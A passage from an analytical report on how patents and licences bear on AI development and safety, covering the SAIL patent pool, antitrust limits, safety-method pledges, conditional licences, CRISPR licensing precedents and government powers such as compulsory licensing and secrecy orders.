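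Each participant licenses its relevant patents to all the others. CMS describes the licence as worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive, so an owner can still license its patents to outsiders, for a fee if it wishes. A member cannot pass its licence on to another company. This could matter for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model from Meta and retrains it may need a licence to another member's patents for the retraining, and Meta cannot grant one.

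The licence covers foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, and their supporting software, including training software. It excludes hardware, applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of a model. Genentech can therefore use IBM's patents to train a general model but may need a separate licence for a drug-discovery model. SAIL defines this scope with a general description, so members may disagree about where a foundation model ends and an application begins. OIN avoids some disputes of this kind by listing the covered software packages by name.

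Any organisation can apply if it accepts the terms and is not on certain US government lists of restricted parties. The annual fee is $25,000, though young companies may get a discount. Linda Biel, managing director of Jamster Capital, told Scherer that SAIL had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with "a history of not respecting IP rights".

SAIL's membership agreement also governs what happens when a member leaves, but neither its launch announcement nor CMS's summary describes those terms. They matter because SAIL depends so heavily on IBM. If IBM could leave and withdraw its patents, members that had built products on them could face infringement claims. Under OIN's rules, the licences IBM had already granted would continue, and only members that joined after it left would lack them.

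### How many patents SAIL covers

Published totals for SAIL's patents conflict. SAIL stated that its members had acquired and filed over 33,000 patent families since 2019, but did not limit this figure to AI patents or to patents that the licence covers. Scherer reported it as 33,000 patents on foundational AI. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* kept SAIL's description but changed "families" to "patents". A family can contain several patents, so the two counts may differ. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, gives a total of more than 20,000 patents but does not explain what it includes.

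The number of patents that members actually share is probably far smaller. Scherer reported estimates, based on LexisNexis data, that IBM supplies 60.2% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. About 41.2% of Anthropic's own portfolio qualifies. PatentVest counted about 17 Anthropic families, so about seven would qualify. If seven families are 0.3% of the total, the total is roughly 2,300. This estimate is crude because it combines two databases, and one family more or less at Anthropic would change it by hundreds. But it suggests that members share a few thousand families at most.

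Anthropic gains because it contributes about seven families and receives access to some 2,300. IBM gives up the chance to charge Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft for its AI patents, and gets little in return from anyone except Microsoft. It must expect some other benefit, such as customers for its AI services or fewer disputes. Only 4.3% of its portfolio qualifies, so IBM can still use the rest to earn royalties or threaten a countersuit.

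Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI were not members at launch, and none is publicly known to have joined by early December 2026. Google has more generative AI patent families than IBM, so it would probably give more than it received. OpenAI has too few patents for that to be its reason, but it may see little danger from the members' patents. Almost a third of them come from Microsoft, which is one of OpenAI's main investors and has a separate intellectual property agreement with it.

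Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested to Scherer that some leading companies prefer proprietary tools because they are doing well and want to keep their position. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, another think tank, thinks membership could "snowball", because each new member makes the licence more valuable to the next. OIN grew this way, but it was free for 20 years and its members all used the same software.

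### Outsiders and entrants

SAIL's founders say they want to spend money on research instead of legal disputes, but its licence protects them least against the companies causing those disputes. The licence binds only members, and a non-practising entity has no reason to join. Such an entity makes no products, so free access to IBM's patents is worth nothing to it, and joining would mean giving up its only source of income. The University of Tennessee's licensing arm sued Anthropic three months after SAIL's launch. Flinn AI Technologies followed on 12 November, according to Hetzscholdt's machine-written account.

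SAIL can still reduce the supply of patents to such plaintiffs. OIN states that 87% of non-practising entities' patents came from operating companies. If IBM sells a patent after licensing it to the other members, the buyer should be unable to use it against them for anything the licence covers. The LOT Network, which Google and others founded in 2014, focuses on this problem. Its members can still sue each other, but if one sells a patent to a non-practising entity, the rest automatically receive a licence. This would suit a company like Google, which may want protection from outsiders without letting rivals use its patents.

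Whether SAIL helps entrants depends on their alternatives. Amanda Brock, head of the British open technology group OpenUK, says SAIL's high price is "inhibiting" and will probably keep it mostly American. She also questions why the founders did not extend OIN, which already had thousands of members. Her point about price is weak for large companies, since OIN now charges them $24,000. But a company with $20 million in revenue would pay OIN $1,000 and SAIL $25,000, unless SAIL gave it a discount.

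Even so, Scherer notes that the fee is a fraction of the millions companies typically spend on a patent dispute. In the earlier example of legal costs, a patent suit cost an entrant $2.2 million on average, so the fee is worth paying if membership lowers the yearly chance of a suit by a little over one percentage point. But members have rarely sued anyone over AI patents, and membership does not stop outsiders from suing. An entrant might reasonably wait to join until a member threatens it, although it would then negotiate from a weaker position.

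An entrant may lose more by sharing its patents than by paying the fee. If its main asset is a patented way to train models cheaply, joining would let Microsoft and Meta, which have far more computing power, use the method for free. The entrant would gain access to thousands of patents in return, but might need few of them. An entrant with no patents has more reason to join, because it shares nothing and gains protection from the members' patents. SAIL therefore favours companies that build and sell models over those that invent methods and license them.

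### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who share patents through a pool must also comply with antitrust law. The main question is whether the patents are complements, which a product needs together, or substitutes, which do the same job. If a developer needs two patents from different owners, a pool saves it a second negotiation and can lower the combined royalty. If the two patents cover rival ways to halve the cost of training, their owners would normally compete on price, and a pool would let them charge more instead.

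The US Justice Department approved a pool for the MPEG-2 video standard in 1997 partly because an independent expert checked that each patent was essential, which made the pool unlikely to contain substitutes. The owners also remained free to license their patents separately. The European Commission's 2014 guidelines on technology licensing similarly favoured pools that were open to all interested owners, offered licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and limited the exchange of sensitive information.

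SAIL may well include substitutes, since its members have patented different ways to train and run models. But it charges no royalties, so its members are not using it to fix a price. A stronger objection is that a company has less reason to invent something if it must share the invention with competitors. The US guidelines on intellectual property licensing, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission updated in 2017, mention this danger. They also warn that shutting a company out can be unlawful if the members together have market power and the company cannot compete without access. Those conditions would be hard to show with Google, OpenAI and Nvidia outside SAIL.

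Some historical evidence supports the concern about research. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) studied the first American patent pool, which sewing machine makers formed in 1856. Patenting slowed while the pool existed, especially among its members. Improvements in the machines, measured in stitches per minute, also slowed and resumed only after the pool ended in 1877. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2016) examined 20 industries that formed pools in the 1930s, when the government tolerated them. Patenting fell by 14% for each additional patent in a pool, mainly in fields where the pool had combined patents for substitute technologies.

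AI developers seem to rely on secrecy and speed more than on patents to profit from their research, so sharing patents should discourage that research less than if they relied mainly on patents. Members of SAIL can also keep any method secret instead of patenting it. If the licence affects research, it may push companies further towards secrecy, because a patent that every major member can use is worth less than one that excludes them.

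Agreements about safety technology need particular care. In 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to install them only on a common date. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the allegations. Such terms would have meant that no company had to fear being embarrassed by a cleaner competitor. AI developers that share safety patents should therefore stay free to adopt better methods before the others do, and to advertise them.

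### Does SAIL's licence reach safety methods?

SAIL has no separate category for safety, so its coverage of a safety method depends on where in a product the method operates. The following is a reading of its general scope, which the detailed definitions in the membership agreement could change:

| Safety method | Does the licence cover it? |
|---|---|
| Training a model from human feedback or written principles | Probably, as model training |
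| Watermarking text as the model chooses words | Probably, as part of the model's software |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Probably, if the tool counts as supporting software |
| Filtering harmful questions and answers | Unclear: the filter could be supporting software or an application |
| Asking the user to approve an agent's next action | Probably not, as a user interface |
| Checking the advice of a medical assistant | Probably not, as a use in a particular field |
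| Keeping tamper-evident records on a chip | No, because it is hardware |

The exclusion of hardware matters most, because safety standards for chips are especially exposed to patent claims.

SAIL's members also seem to own few of the relevant patents, since OpenAI, Google, Intel, Sony and Digimarc are all outside it. Because only members benefit, the licence would not help a university or small company that had not joined, even if making its model safer would protect everyone.

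### What a pledge for safety methods would need

No AI developer is known to have made a patent pledge specifically for safety methods. OpenAI's general pledge covers its own safety methods, with the exceptions described above. A company could make a safety-specific pledge without waiting for others and would give up little, since most developers have few safety patents and rarely enforce any.

The pledge should protect everyone, including direct competitors and makers of closed products. Limiting it to open-source software, as Google did with its pledge, would exclude most of the leading models, where a missing safeguard could do the most damage. The pledge should also cover independent implementations of a method, not only the code the company releases, because a developer with a different architecture will usually have to write its own.

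Defining a safety method is harder. A list of patents is clear but soon goes out of date, while a description such as "methods that reduce harm" would stay current but invite disputes, particularly over training from human feedback, which also makes a model more useful. The company could combine the two by listing its existing patents, promising to review new ones every year, and covering any other patent when somebody uses it to test, monitor or limit a model. If it leaves out methods that also improve capabilities, it should say which, so that nobody relies on a promise that does not apply.

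The company should make the promise irrevocable and commit to selling the patents only to buyers who agree to honour it. The promise should end only for a party that enforces its own patents against someone else's safety method. An author who sued over copyright, or a researcher who published an embarrassing flaw, would then keep the protection. A company could add other conditions, such as rules on users' behaviour, but each would make the promise harder to rely on.

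A pledge that only gives permission to use patents may change little, as happened with the Eco-Patent Commons, a scheme for sharing green patents. The pledge would do more if the company also released working code, test results and the name of someone who could answer engineers' questions. The company should invite users to report what they adopt, without making this a condition of use. Without such reports, nobody will know whether the pledge worked, and managers may drop it, as members of the Eco-Patent Commons did.

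Patents held by others would remain a problem. Developers could buy some of them before a non-practising entity does, as OIN did with Microsoft's. They could also pay jointly to challenge weak ones at the patent office. Neither step would require the developers to agree on how safe their models should be.

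## Can licences make developers act more safely?

A patent pledge gives the same permission to careful and careless developers. An owner who wants to favour the careful ones can offer a conditional licence instead, which allows use only while the user follows stated terms. For example, a company could license a training method to any developer that lets outsiders test its models before release. A developer that skipped the tests would lose permission, and the owner could sue.

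A licence with safety conditions can influence only developers who need it. If they can get an equally good method elsewhere, they will refuse any condition more burdensome than switching. The table compares four proposals for making AI safer through licences.

| Proposal | Who owns the right | What counts as a breach | Who can sue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Licenses | The developer that releases the model, data or code | A banned use, or passing the model on without the bans | The owner | An order to stop, or damages |
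| A "viral" safety licence | Everyone whose licensed code or model is in the product | Skipping a required safety step, such as an audit | Any of those owners, perhaps after a committee finds a breach | The same, and perhaps a halt to publishing related work |
| A trusted enforcer | Developers, who hand their enforcement powers to one body | Breaking the shared ethical terms | The enforcement body | Fines, warnings and recalls |
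| A conditional patent pool | The member companies | Breaking the pool's standards | The patent owners | Loss of the licence, then a patent suit |

### Responsible AI Licenses

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) forbid harmful uses of a model, dataset or program. The best-known type, OpenRAIL, lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying a fee, as long as they obey a list of restrictions. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes the licences, anyone who releases a modified version must impose at least the same restrictions on its users.

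*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts the restrictions in the main licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences ban discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while fewer mention medical advice or weapons. None of the restrictions is a general duty to test a modified model before releasing it. The licences also do not bind the original developer, so they do little to make that developer more careful.

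In January 2024, 41,700 repositories (project pages) on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used RAILs. That was 24% of the repositories with a licence, up from 1% in September 2022. RAILs ranked second by number of repositories, behind the permissive Apache licence, and fourth by downloads. Much of the growth probably came from modified versions of a few well-known models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, because modified versions had to carry the same restrictions as the originals.

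RAILs seem to have lost ground since then. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) ranked the OpenRAIL family third in May 2026, behind Apache and MIT. In June 2025, the general OpenRAIL label appeared on 37,240 of Hugging Face's nearly 1.8 million models, or about 2%, though that count omits models labelled with a specific licence in the family. About half of the site's models had no licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*.

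There is no public record of an owner suing over a use that a RAIL forbids. The RAIL Initiative advises owners to contact the user first, then ask the hosting site to remove the offending model, and go to court only as a last resort. These steps can work against someone who openly republishes a model without its restrictions, but an owner is unlikely to notice someone who downloads the model and misuses it in private. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) therefore calls for better ways to check whether users obey the licence.

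Meta's licence for its Llama models has similar restrictions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool for military intelligence on an early Llama model. Meta said its terms did not allow this, but it is not known to have sued anyone over it.

A lawsuit would be difficult even with good evidence. Copyright in model weights is doubtful, and even if it exists, it might not cover the breach. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Using a model to harass someone may not involve any of those rights. The owner would then have only a contract claim and would have to prove its own loss, although the victim suffered most of the harm.

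McDuff and colleagues argue that the restrictions deter misuse even without lawsuits, because corporate legal departments check that their companies comply with licences. That is plausible for established companies, but it would not stop a fraudster or a foreign army.

Users have also resisted a term that could have mattered for safety. Early OpenRAIL licences required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model, in case the developer had to fix a dangerous fault. A later version dropped this requirement after critics objected that users might have to pay for updates that performed worse.

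### A safety licence that spreads

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Vendrov and Kozak propose licence conditions on how developers build AI. Their model is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes software containing GPL code to release the whole program under the GPL. This duty passes to every later user of the code.

Under a safety licence, a developer that used the licensed code or model would have to follow a list of safety practices. These could include training the model to resist attacks and showing it to an outside reviewer before release. Anyone who built on the result would take on the same duties. A committee of respected experts could decide whether someone had broken the licence, with lawsuits as the last resort.

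A commenter on the proposal objected that large companies avoid GPL code and write their own. Another replied that companies avoid the GPL because it would stop them from keeping their software proprietary, while most of the safety terms would add only a small cost. This is a good answer for terms that cost little to follow. But Vendrov and Kozak also consider requiring every user to follow the latest version of the licence, since many safety measures do not exist yet. A company that agreed would have to follow future terms written by someone else, without knowing what they would require.

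The GPL's duty to share code applies only to those who distribute the software, so a company can run modified GPL code on its own servers and sell the results without sharing anything. Most frontier developers sell access to their models this way, so a safety licence would also have to cover use without distribution.

Courts have enforced the GPL against large companies, as Vendrov and Kozak point out. But *Scary Copyleft* (2020) notes that users have no duty to report what they do with the code, and that many owners set aside no money to check. Some well-known software foundations have promised to limit how they enforce the licence.

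Copyright protects the code but not the method, so a company can avoid a licence's conditions by writing new code that does the same job. AI has made this much easier. *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* describes how someone used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite about 512,000 lines of leaked code from Anthropic's Claude Code in another programming language overnight. The maintainers of another project used Claude Code to rewrite their software, then replaced its GPL-style licence with a permissive one. The project's original author saw this as a possible breach, and a court might agree if the AI worked from the old code.

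A trained model is much harder to replace than code, because a rival would have to pay for the training again. A viral licence would therefore have the most influence if it covered the model's weights, but the copyright claim is weakest for weights.

*The case for contextual copyleft* (2026) proposes a licence under which anyone who trains a model on open-source code must accept duties that also cover the model. This would work only if developers needed permission to train, which they don't if training is fair use, as two California judges held for books in 2025.

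### A trusted enforcer

To address the lack of enforcement, Schmit, Doerr and Wagner proposed in *Science* in 2023 that developers share models and data under licences with ethical conditions, and give one body the power to enforce them all. In Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023), Schmit and Wagner explain that the conditions might require companies to assess and disclose risks, label deepfakes and report bias. The body could fine offenders, issue recalls and encourage whistleblowers. They call the body a "troll for good" because it would collect rights and sue over them as a patent troll does.

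A specialised body could afford investigators and lawyers that a university laboratory could not. But it would need more legal power than a licence alone can give. Only a government can impose a fine. A private body could write payments for breaches into the contract, but US courts refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the likely loss, because they treat it as a penalty.

Developers also cannot transfer only the right to sue. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a copyright claimant must own one of the exclusive rights in the work, such as the right to copy it. Developers would therefore have to transfer part of their ownership to the body. Programmers have long assigned copyright in some GNU software to the Free Software Foundation, but a company would hesitate to do the same with a valuable model.

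Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run the body and where it would be based. They expect developers outside the scheme to struggle as more models and data become available only to those inside. That would mainly put pressure on small developers, because the leading companies would lose little by staying out. Their own models are usually better than anything they could get from a shared collection.

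### A patent pool with ethical standards

Calvin and Leung suggest that AI companies could pool their patents and share them only with those who follow agreed ethical standards. A company can already refuse to license its patents to a maker of autonomous weapons, for example, but if the whole pool refused, that maker would lose access to many patents at once. The pool could also expel members that broke its standards.

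Patents have an advantage over copyright here because they also cover a competitor that writes its own code for the same method. But expulsion from a patent-sharing group is a threat only if the patents matter and their owners might sue. The Shared AI License Foundation, the closest existing arrangement, has published no safety standard that members must meet. Its members rarely enforce their AI patents, so an expelled company could probably carry on as before.

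A developer may also need only a few of the pool's patents. Biotechnology companies gave this reason for doubting that a pool would succeed in gene editing. In Managing IP's *CRISPR patent pool unlikely, say therapeutics businesses*, a Novartis lawyer estimated that about 60 US patents were relevant, but said a company might need only a few of them from one or two owners. It would be cheaper to deal with those owners directly. An AI company could likewise avoid a pool's safety conditions by licensing directly from the patent owners, unless they had agreed not to license separately. Such an agreement would raise its own antitrust problems.

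### The gene-editing precedent

Some patent owners in genetics already restrict how others use their inventions. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. In 2016 it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto but banned three uses.

Rozen's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* gives the institute's reasons. Gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, could disrupt ecosystems. Sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Changes to tobacco plants might increase smoking, so licensees may alter tobacco only for basic research or to manufacture other products. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) reports that the institute's earlier licence to Editas Medicine forbade changes to human embryos and reproductive cells.

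Guerrini and colleagues see advantages in such licences. A patent owner can act alone while lawmakers are still deliberating, and can enforce the terms in court. The restrictions expire with the patent, which gives society time to decide without binding it forever. But buyers pay less for a restricted licence, and the owner has to make difficult ethical judgements for everyone else. Jacob Sherkow, one of the paper's authors, later said that the approach "relies on private interests to police the social harms of a private activity", quoted in the Progress Educational Trust's *Human germline genome editing could be curbed by patent law*.

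The restrictions also reach customers further down the supply chain. Sigma-Aldrich's *CRISPR/Cas9 Limited Use Label License* applies to laboratories that buy CRISPR materials from the company. A buyer that breaks the terms immediately loses the right to use the product and must destroy it, along with any cells or animals made with it and their offspring. An equivalent AI licence would require a developer that broke its terms to delete every model trained with the licensed method and every model derived from those.

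Switching to another patent owner does not necessarily free a licensee from such bans. Caribou Biosciences' *Caribou Limited Use Label License* also excludes gene drives and changes to human embryos. Feedstuffs' *DuPont Pioneer, Broad Institute partner on CRISPR licensing in ag* reports that the Broad Institute and the seed company DuPont Pioneer agreed to license their CRISPR patents together for agriculture, excluding gene drives and tobacco products for human use. This is close to a conditional patent pool, and it shows that competing owners can agree on a few specific bans.

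Less is known about whether licensees comply. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* says the institute has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014, but not how the institute checks compliance. At least one of its commercial licences requires a yearly report on the licensee's research, which might reveal a breach. There is no public record of a licensee breaking the bans or of the institute suing over them.

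That record is weak evidence that the bans changed anyone's behaviour. According to Rozen, nobody had sold sterile seeds in the 30 years since the idea appeared. US law already prevented clinical trials that would produce babies from edited embryos. The licences mostly forbid things that companies had little reason to do or were not allowed to do. AI developers, by contrast, have strong commercial reasons to release a model early or to make it more capable.

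Patents also did not prevent the most notorious use of CRISPR. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court jailed him for practising medicine illegally, not for infringing a patent. The Broad Institute does not license its CRISPR technology for use in editing embryos, but it lets academics do research without a written licence, so it often has no signed contract to enforce against them.

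The biologist Kevin Esvelt's plan for gene-drive patents was closer to an AI safety licence. Guerrini and colleagues report that he intended to enforce the patents against academics who did not disclose their research plans and the safety issues. A similar AI licence would require developers to disclose safety information without banning any kind of research.

### Patents intended to slow AI

Some people who worry about AI risk have proposed on online forums that activists patent methods for making AI more powerful, refuse to license them and sue anyone who uses them. Donors would pay the legal costs. In one version, the activists would patent plausible ideas without testing them, so that they could sue anyone who made the ideas work while avoiding advancing the technology themselves.

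US law does not require an inventor to build an invention before patenting it. But the patent office can reject an application that offers only a vague guess, and a good description shows every developer how to build the invention. Developers in countries where the activists had no patent could use that description immediately.

Critics on the forums also pointed out that the activists would struggle to detect a method used inside a private data centre. The activists would find it easier to sue developers that publish papers or release open models. Universities could be at risk too because, as Calvin and Leung note, the United States has no research exemption like the EU's. Activists could promise not to sue academics, but this would not protect open companies.

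A developer can also design around a patent. One forum post mentioned FlashAttention, a way of computing attention faster on AI chips, as the kind of method activists might patent. Suppose such a method cuts training time by 20%. A developer that lost access to it would need 12.5 weeks for a run that used to take 10, or less if it found a substitute. To cause a long delay, the activists would need patents on many methods or on one that nobody could replace.

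A patent often takes three to five years to obtain, and the owner cannot get an injunction before then. This delay is a stronger objection than the patent's expiry after 20 years, since AI methods usually go out of date much sooner than that.

Even a successful lawsuit might not stop the developer. Courts rarely grant injunctions to owners who only enforce patents. Activists who had never sold a licence could argue more convincingly than an ordinary patent troll that money would not compensate them. But the court might still award them a royalty instead, and they would then earn money from the technology they wanted to stop.

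The most serious objection is that lawsuits would make developers more secretive, as in one of Calvin and Leung's scenarios. Companies might even withhold safety research that reveals how they train their models.

One critic on the forums feared that the leading companies would instead patent more of their own methods in self-defence, revealing them to competitors. This argument persuaded at least one supporter of activist patents to give up the idea for AI. But companies seem less likely to patent their methods than to keep them secret, because patents are no use for countersuing activists who make no products. Either response would make the plan less effective, and greater secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether AI is safe.

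### When competitors refuse together

US antitrust law generally lets a single owner refuse to license its patents. Calvin and Leung warn that a joint refusal by competitors is riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that an industry association had refused to approve its gas burner and that gas companies would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. A patent pool that denied licences to AI developers for failing its safety test could face a similar complaint.

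A good motive might not protect the pool from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could not justify a joint refusal merely by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous.

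A conditional pool would face the most legal risk when its patents were strong enough to change a developer's behaviour, because competitors would then find it hard to do without them. It could reduce that risk by publishing precise standards, applying them equally to members and outsiders, and having an independent body run the tests. A duty to test models would carry much less legal risk than a promise not to compete. Vendrov and Kozak's list of possible terms includes one such promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building very advanced AI.

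### Which conditions would a rich developer accept?

A developer that cares only about cost will accept a safety condition in a licence if it is cheaper than every way of avoiding it. Suppose a patented training method saves a developer $40 million a year compared with the best alternative. If the developer used the method without a licence, it would face a 20% chance each year of a lawsuit costing $150 million, or an average of $30 million a year. It would therefore accept a condition costing up to $30 million a year.

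| Condition | Yearly cost to the developer | Would it accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | $1 million | Yes |
| Let outsiders test each model before release | $10 million | Yes |
| Delay each new model by a month | $300 million | No |
| Stop building more capable models | Billions | No |

The figures are invented, but the order is realistic. A large developer can earn so much from an early release that no single training method is worth a long delay. It can also pay researchers to find an alternative. A start-up may have no alternative and might have to accept stricter terms, so demanding conditions could burden small developers while the largest avoid them.

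Owners can ask for more if the developer needs a continuing supply. A developer that has learned a method can keep using it after a dispute, but a company that rents out computing power or provides daily data can cut off a customer the same day, without going to court. Even a cutoff would have limited effect on a company like Google, which designs its own chips and trains its own models.

A well-funded developer is most likely to comply with licence conditions that are easy to meet and check, such as allowing outside tests and reporting the results. A licence could make these practices more common, especially if many owners used the same terms. A developer that could use other methods would not give up a large commercial advantage to keep a licence.

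## What can governments do with intellectual property law?

A developer that owns a good safety method can refuse to license it. If the developer has patented the method, a government can often override the refusal, as long as somebody pays the owner. Governments have much less power to force an owner to disclose a method it keeps secret. They can also stop an inventor from publishing a method or sending it abroad.

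### Five ways to spread a method

| Tool | Who can invoke it | Who pays | Does it reach secret know-how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | A government or court, under a specific law | The user, through a royalty | Rarely |
| US government use | Federal agencies and their contractors | Taxpayers | No |
| Conditions on publicly funded research | The agency that provides the money | Taxpayers, through the grant | Yes, if the grant requires it |
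| Antitrust remedy | Antitrust agencies or injured companies, through a court | Mostly the owner, which loses royalties | Sometimes |
| Buyout | Any government with a willing seller | Taxpayers | Yes, if the seller agrees to teach the method |

A compulsory licence lets others use a patent without the owner's consent. World Trade Organization rules generally require a would-be user to try negotiating first, except in an emergency, as Moser and Voena explain in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012). The United States has no general compulsory licensing law, only some narrow ones. Under the Clean Air Act, the attorney general can ask a court to order a licence if companies need a patented invention to meet certain pollution limits, no reasonable alternative exists, and the lack of a licence threatens competition. Congress could write a similar rule for patents that companies need to meet a mandatory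 AI safety standard.

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the US government can use any American patent without permission. Calvin and Leung note that the owner cannot stop this and can only claim a market-rate payment. The rule also covers contractors working for the government with its consent. The Pentagon could therefore hire a company to build a patented monitoring method into the Pentagon's own AI systems. It could not authorise every developer to put the method into commercial chatbots, because that use would not be for the government. If the use is sensitive, the owner may not get paid. The government defeated one patent and copyright suit over identification software by invoking the state secrets privilege, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

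The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal money, but the government keeps a free licence for its own use. The funding agency can also require the owner to license the invention to others if, for example, the owner is not meeting a health or safety need. No agency had used this power by the end of 2023. The leading AI developers pay for most of their own research, so the Act probably covers few of their methods. An agency can add further conditions to a grant, such as publishing code and test results, but a company can decline the money.

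A court can order a company to license its patents as a remedy for breaking antitrust law, or the company can agree to do so in a settlement called a consent decree. Some decrees also cover know-how. IBM had to give its licensees technical information about making tabulating machines for five years, according to Justice Department records. In another Justice Department decree, two makers of electrical alloys agreed to help current or potential manufacturers at capped prices. But the government needs evidence of illegal conduct to get such a remedy, and keeping a valuable method secret is legal.

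Governments can make a company share a patented invention more easily than a trade secret because the patent already describes the invention publicly. For a secret, officials would have to learn that it exists and then judge whether the company had handed over everything, including what its engineers know but never wrote down. AI laws let some regulators see trade secrets but do not let them pass those secrets to competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality.

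### German patents after the First World War

The best evidence on compulsory licensing comes from a wartime seizure. In 1917 Congress let American companies use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice in 1918, it authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed German chemical patents to American companies at below-market royalties.

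Moser and Voena compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American companies took at least one licence with 6,912 in which they took none. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% in the licensed fields relative to the others. French inventors, who could not get these licences, did not patent more in the same fields, which suggests that the companies had not simply chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena found a similar effect when they looked at the patents companies could have licensed instead of the ones they did license.

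The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because companies that were allowed to use a patent still had to learn how to make the product. In tests for a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not produce a gout drug by following the confiscated patents. The German company BASF had left critical details out of the patent application for its ammonia process, and American companies took nearly a decade to replicate the process. AI developers would probably learn faster, since the leading ones already employ experts and can test a new method quickly. A small developer might still struggle, and many AI methods would be obsolete within eight years.

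Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany, although opponents fear that it discourages the inventors whose patents others may use. The United States confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the study. German companies may have worked harder because they faced new American competitors.

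German inventors could hardly have planned for the seizure, though. Moser and Voena suggest that the harm to incentives may be limited when a government compels licensing once, in an emergency. AI companies would anticipate a permanent rule and could adjust their research to it.

Congress is considering a measure that resembles the wartime one. A House bill would stop entities on national security watchlists from obtaining or enforcing US patents, according to Esfandiari's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities* (2026). American developers could then use those entities' patented methods in the United States without paying, but would get no help implementing them.

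### The Bell decree and the aircraft pool

The Bell System dominated American telephone service, and its laboratory invented the transistor. In 1956 it settled a seven-year-old antitrust suit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. It also agreed to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured later invention by how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. It found that these citations rose 17% in the first five years, and that young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The published version of the study (Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents of other owners and found that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications.

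The decree failed in the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor with a free licence still had almost nobody to sell to.

The leading AI companies have similar advantages in computing power and access to customers, so free patents would probably help start-ups in specialised fields more than a company trying to build a rival general-purpose model. This limitation matters less for a safety method, because the aim is for other developers to use it, whether or not they overtake its owner.

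The US government also pushed aircraft manufacturers into a patent pool during the First World War. Wright-Martin and Curtiss owned the main aircraft patents, and officials feared that their royalty demands would delay military production. In 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to acquire aircraft patents. That summer the manufacturers agreed instead to share their patents through an association, at an initial charge of $200 per aircraft. Most of the money went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss, and taxpayers bore much of the cost because the government was the main customer.

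Aircraft production then grew enormously, but it probably would have anyway once the military placed large orders, and no study seems to have separated the pool's effect from that of the orders. Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* that patents had not been blocking production and that the government used its buying power to push royalties down. The Justice Department eventually sued the association for reducing competition in research, and a 1975 decree dissolved it. The episode is good evidence that a government can get competitors to share patents quickly, but it gives little evidence that sharing led to better aircraft.

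### Secrecy orders

The US patent office screens applications for inventions that could threaten national security. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). While the order lasts, the office will not publish the application or grant a patent. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret or risk a fine or prison, as Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). In peacetime, the government must renew each order every year.

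Some orders only forbid exports and still let the inventor disclose the invention for ordinary business, while the strictest ones classify it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The numbers have been rising:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
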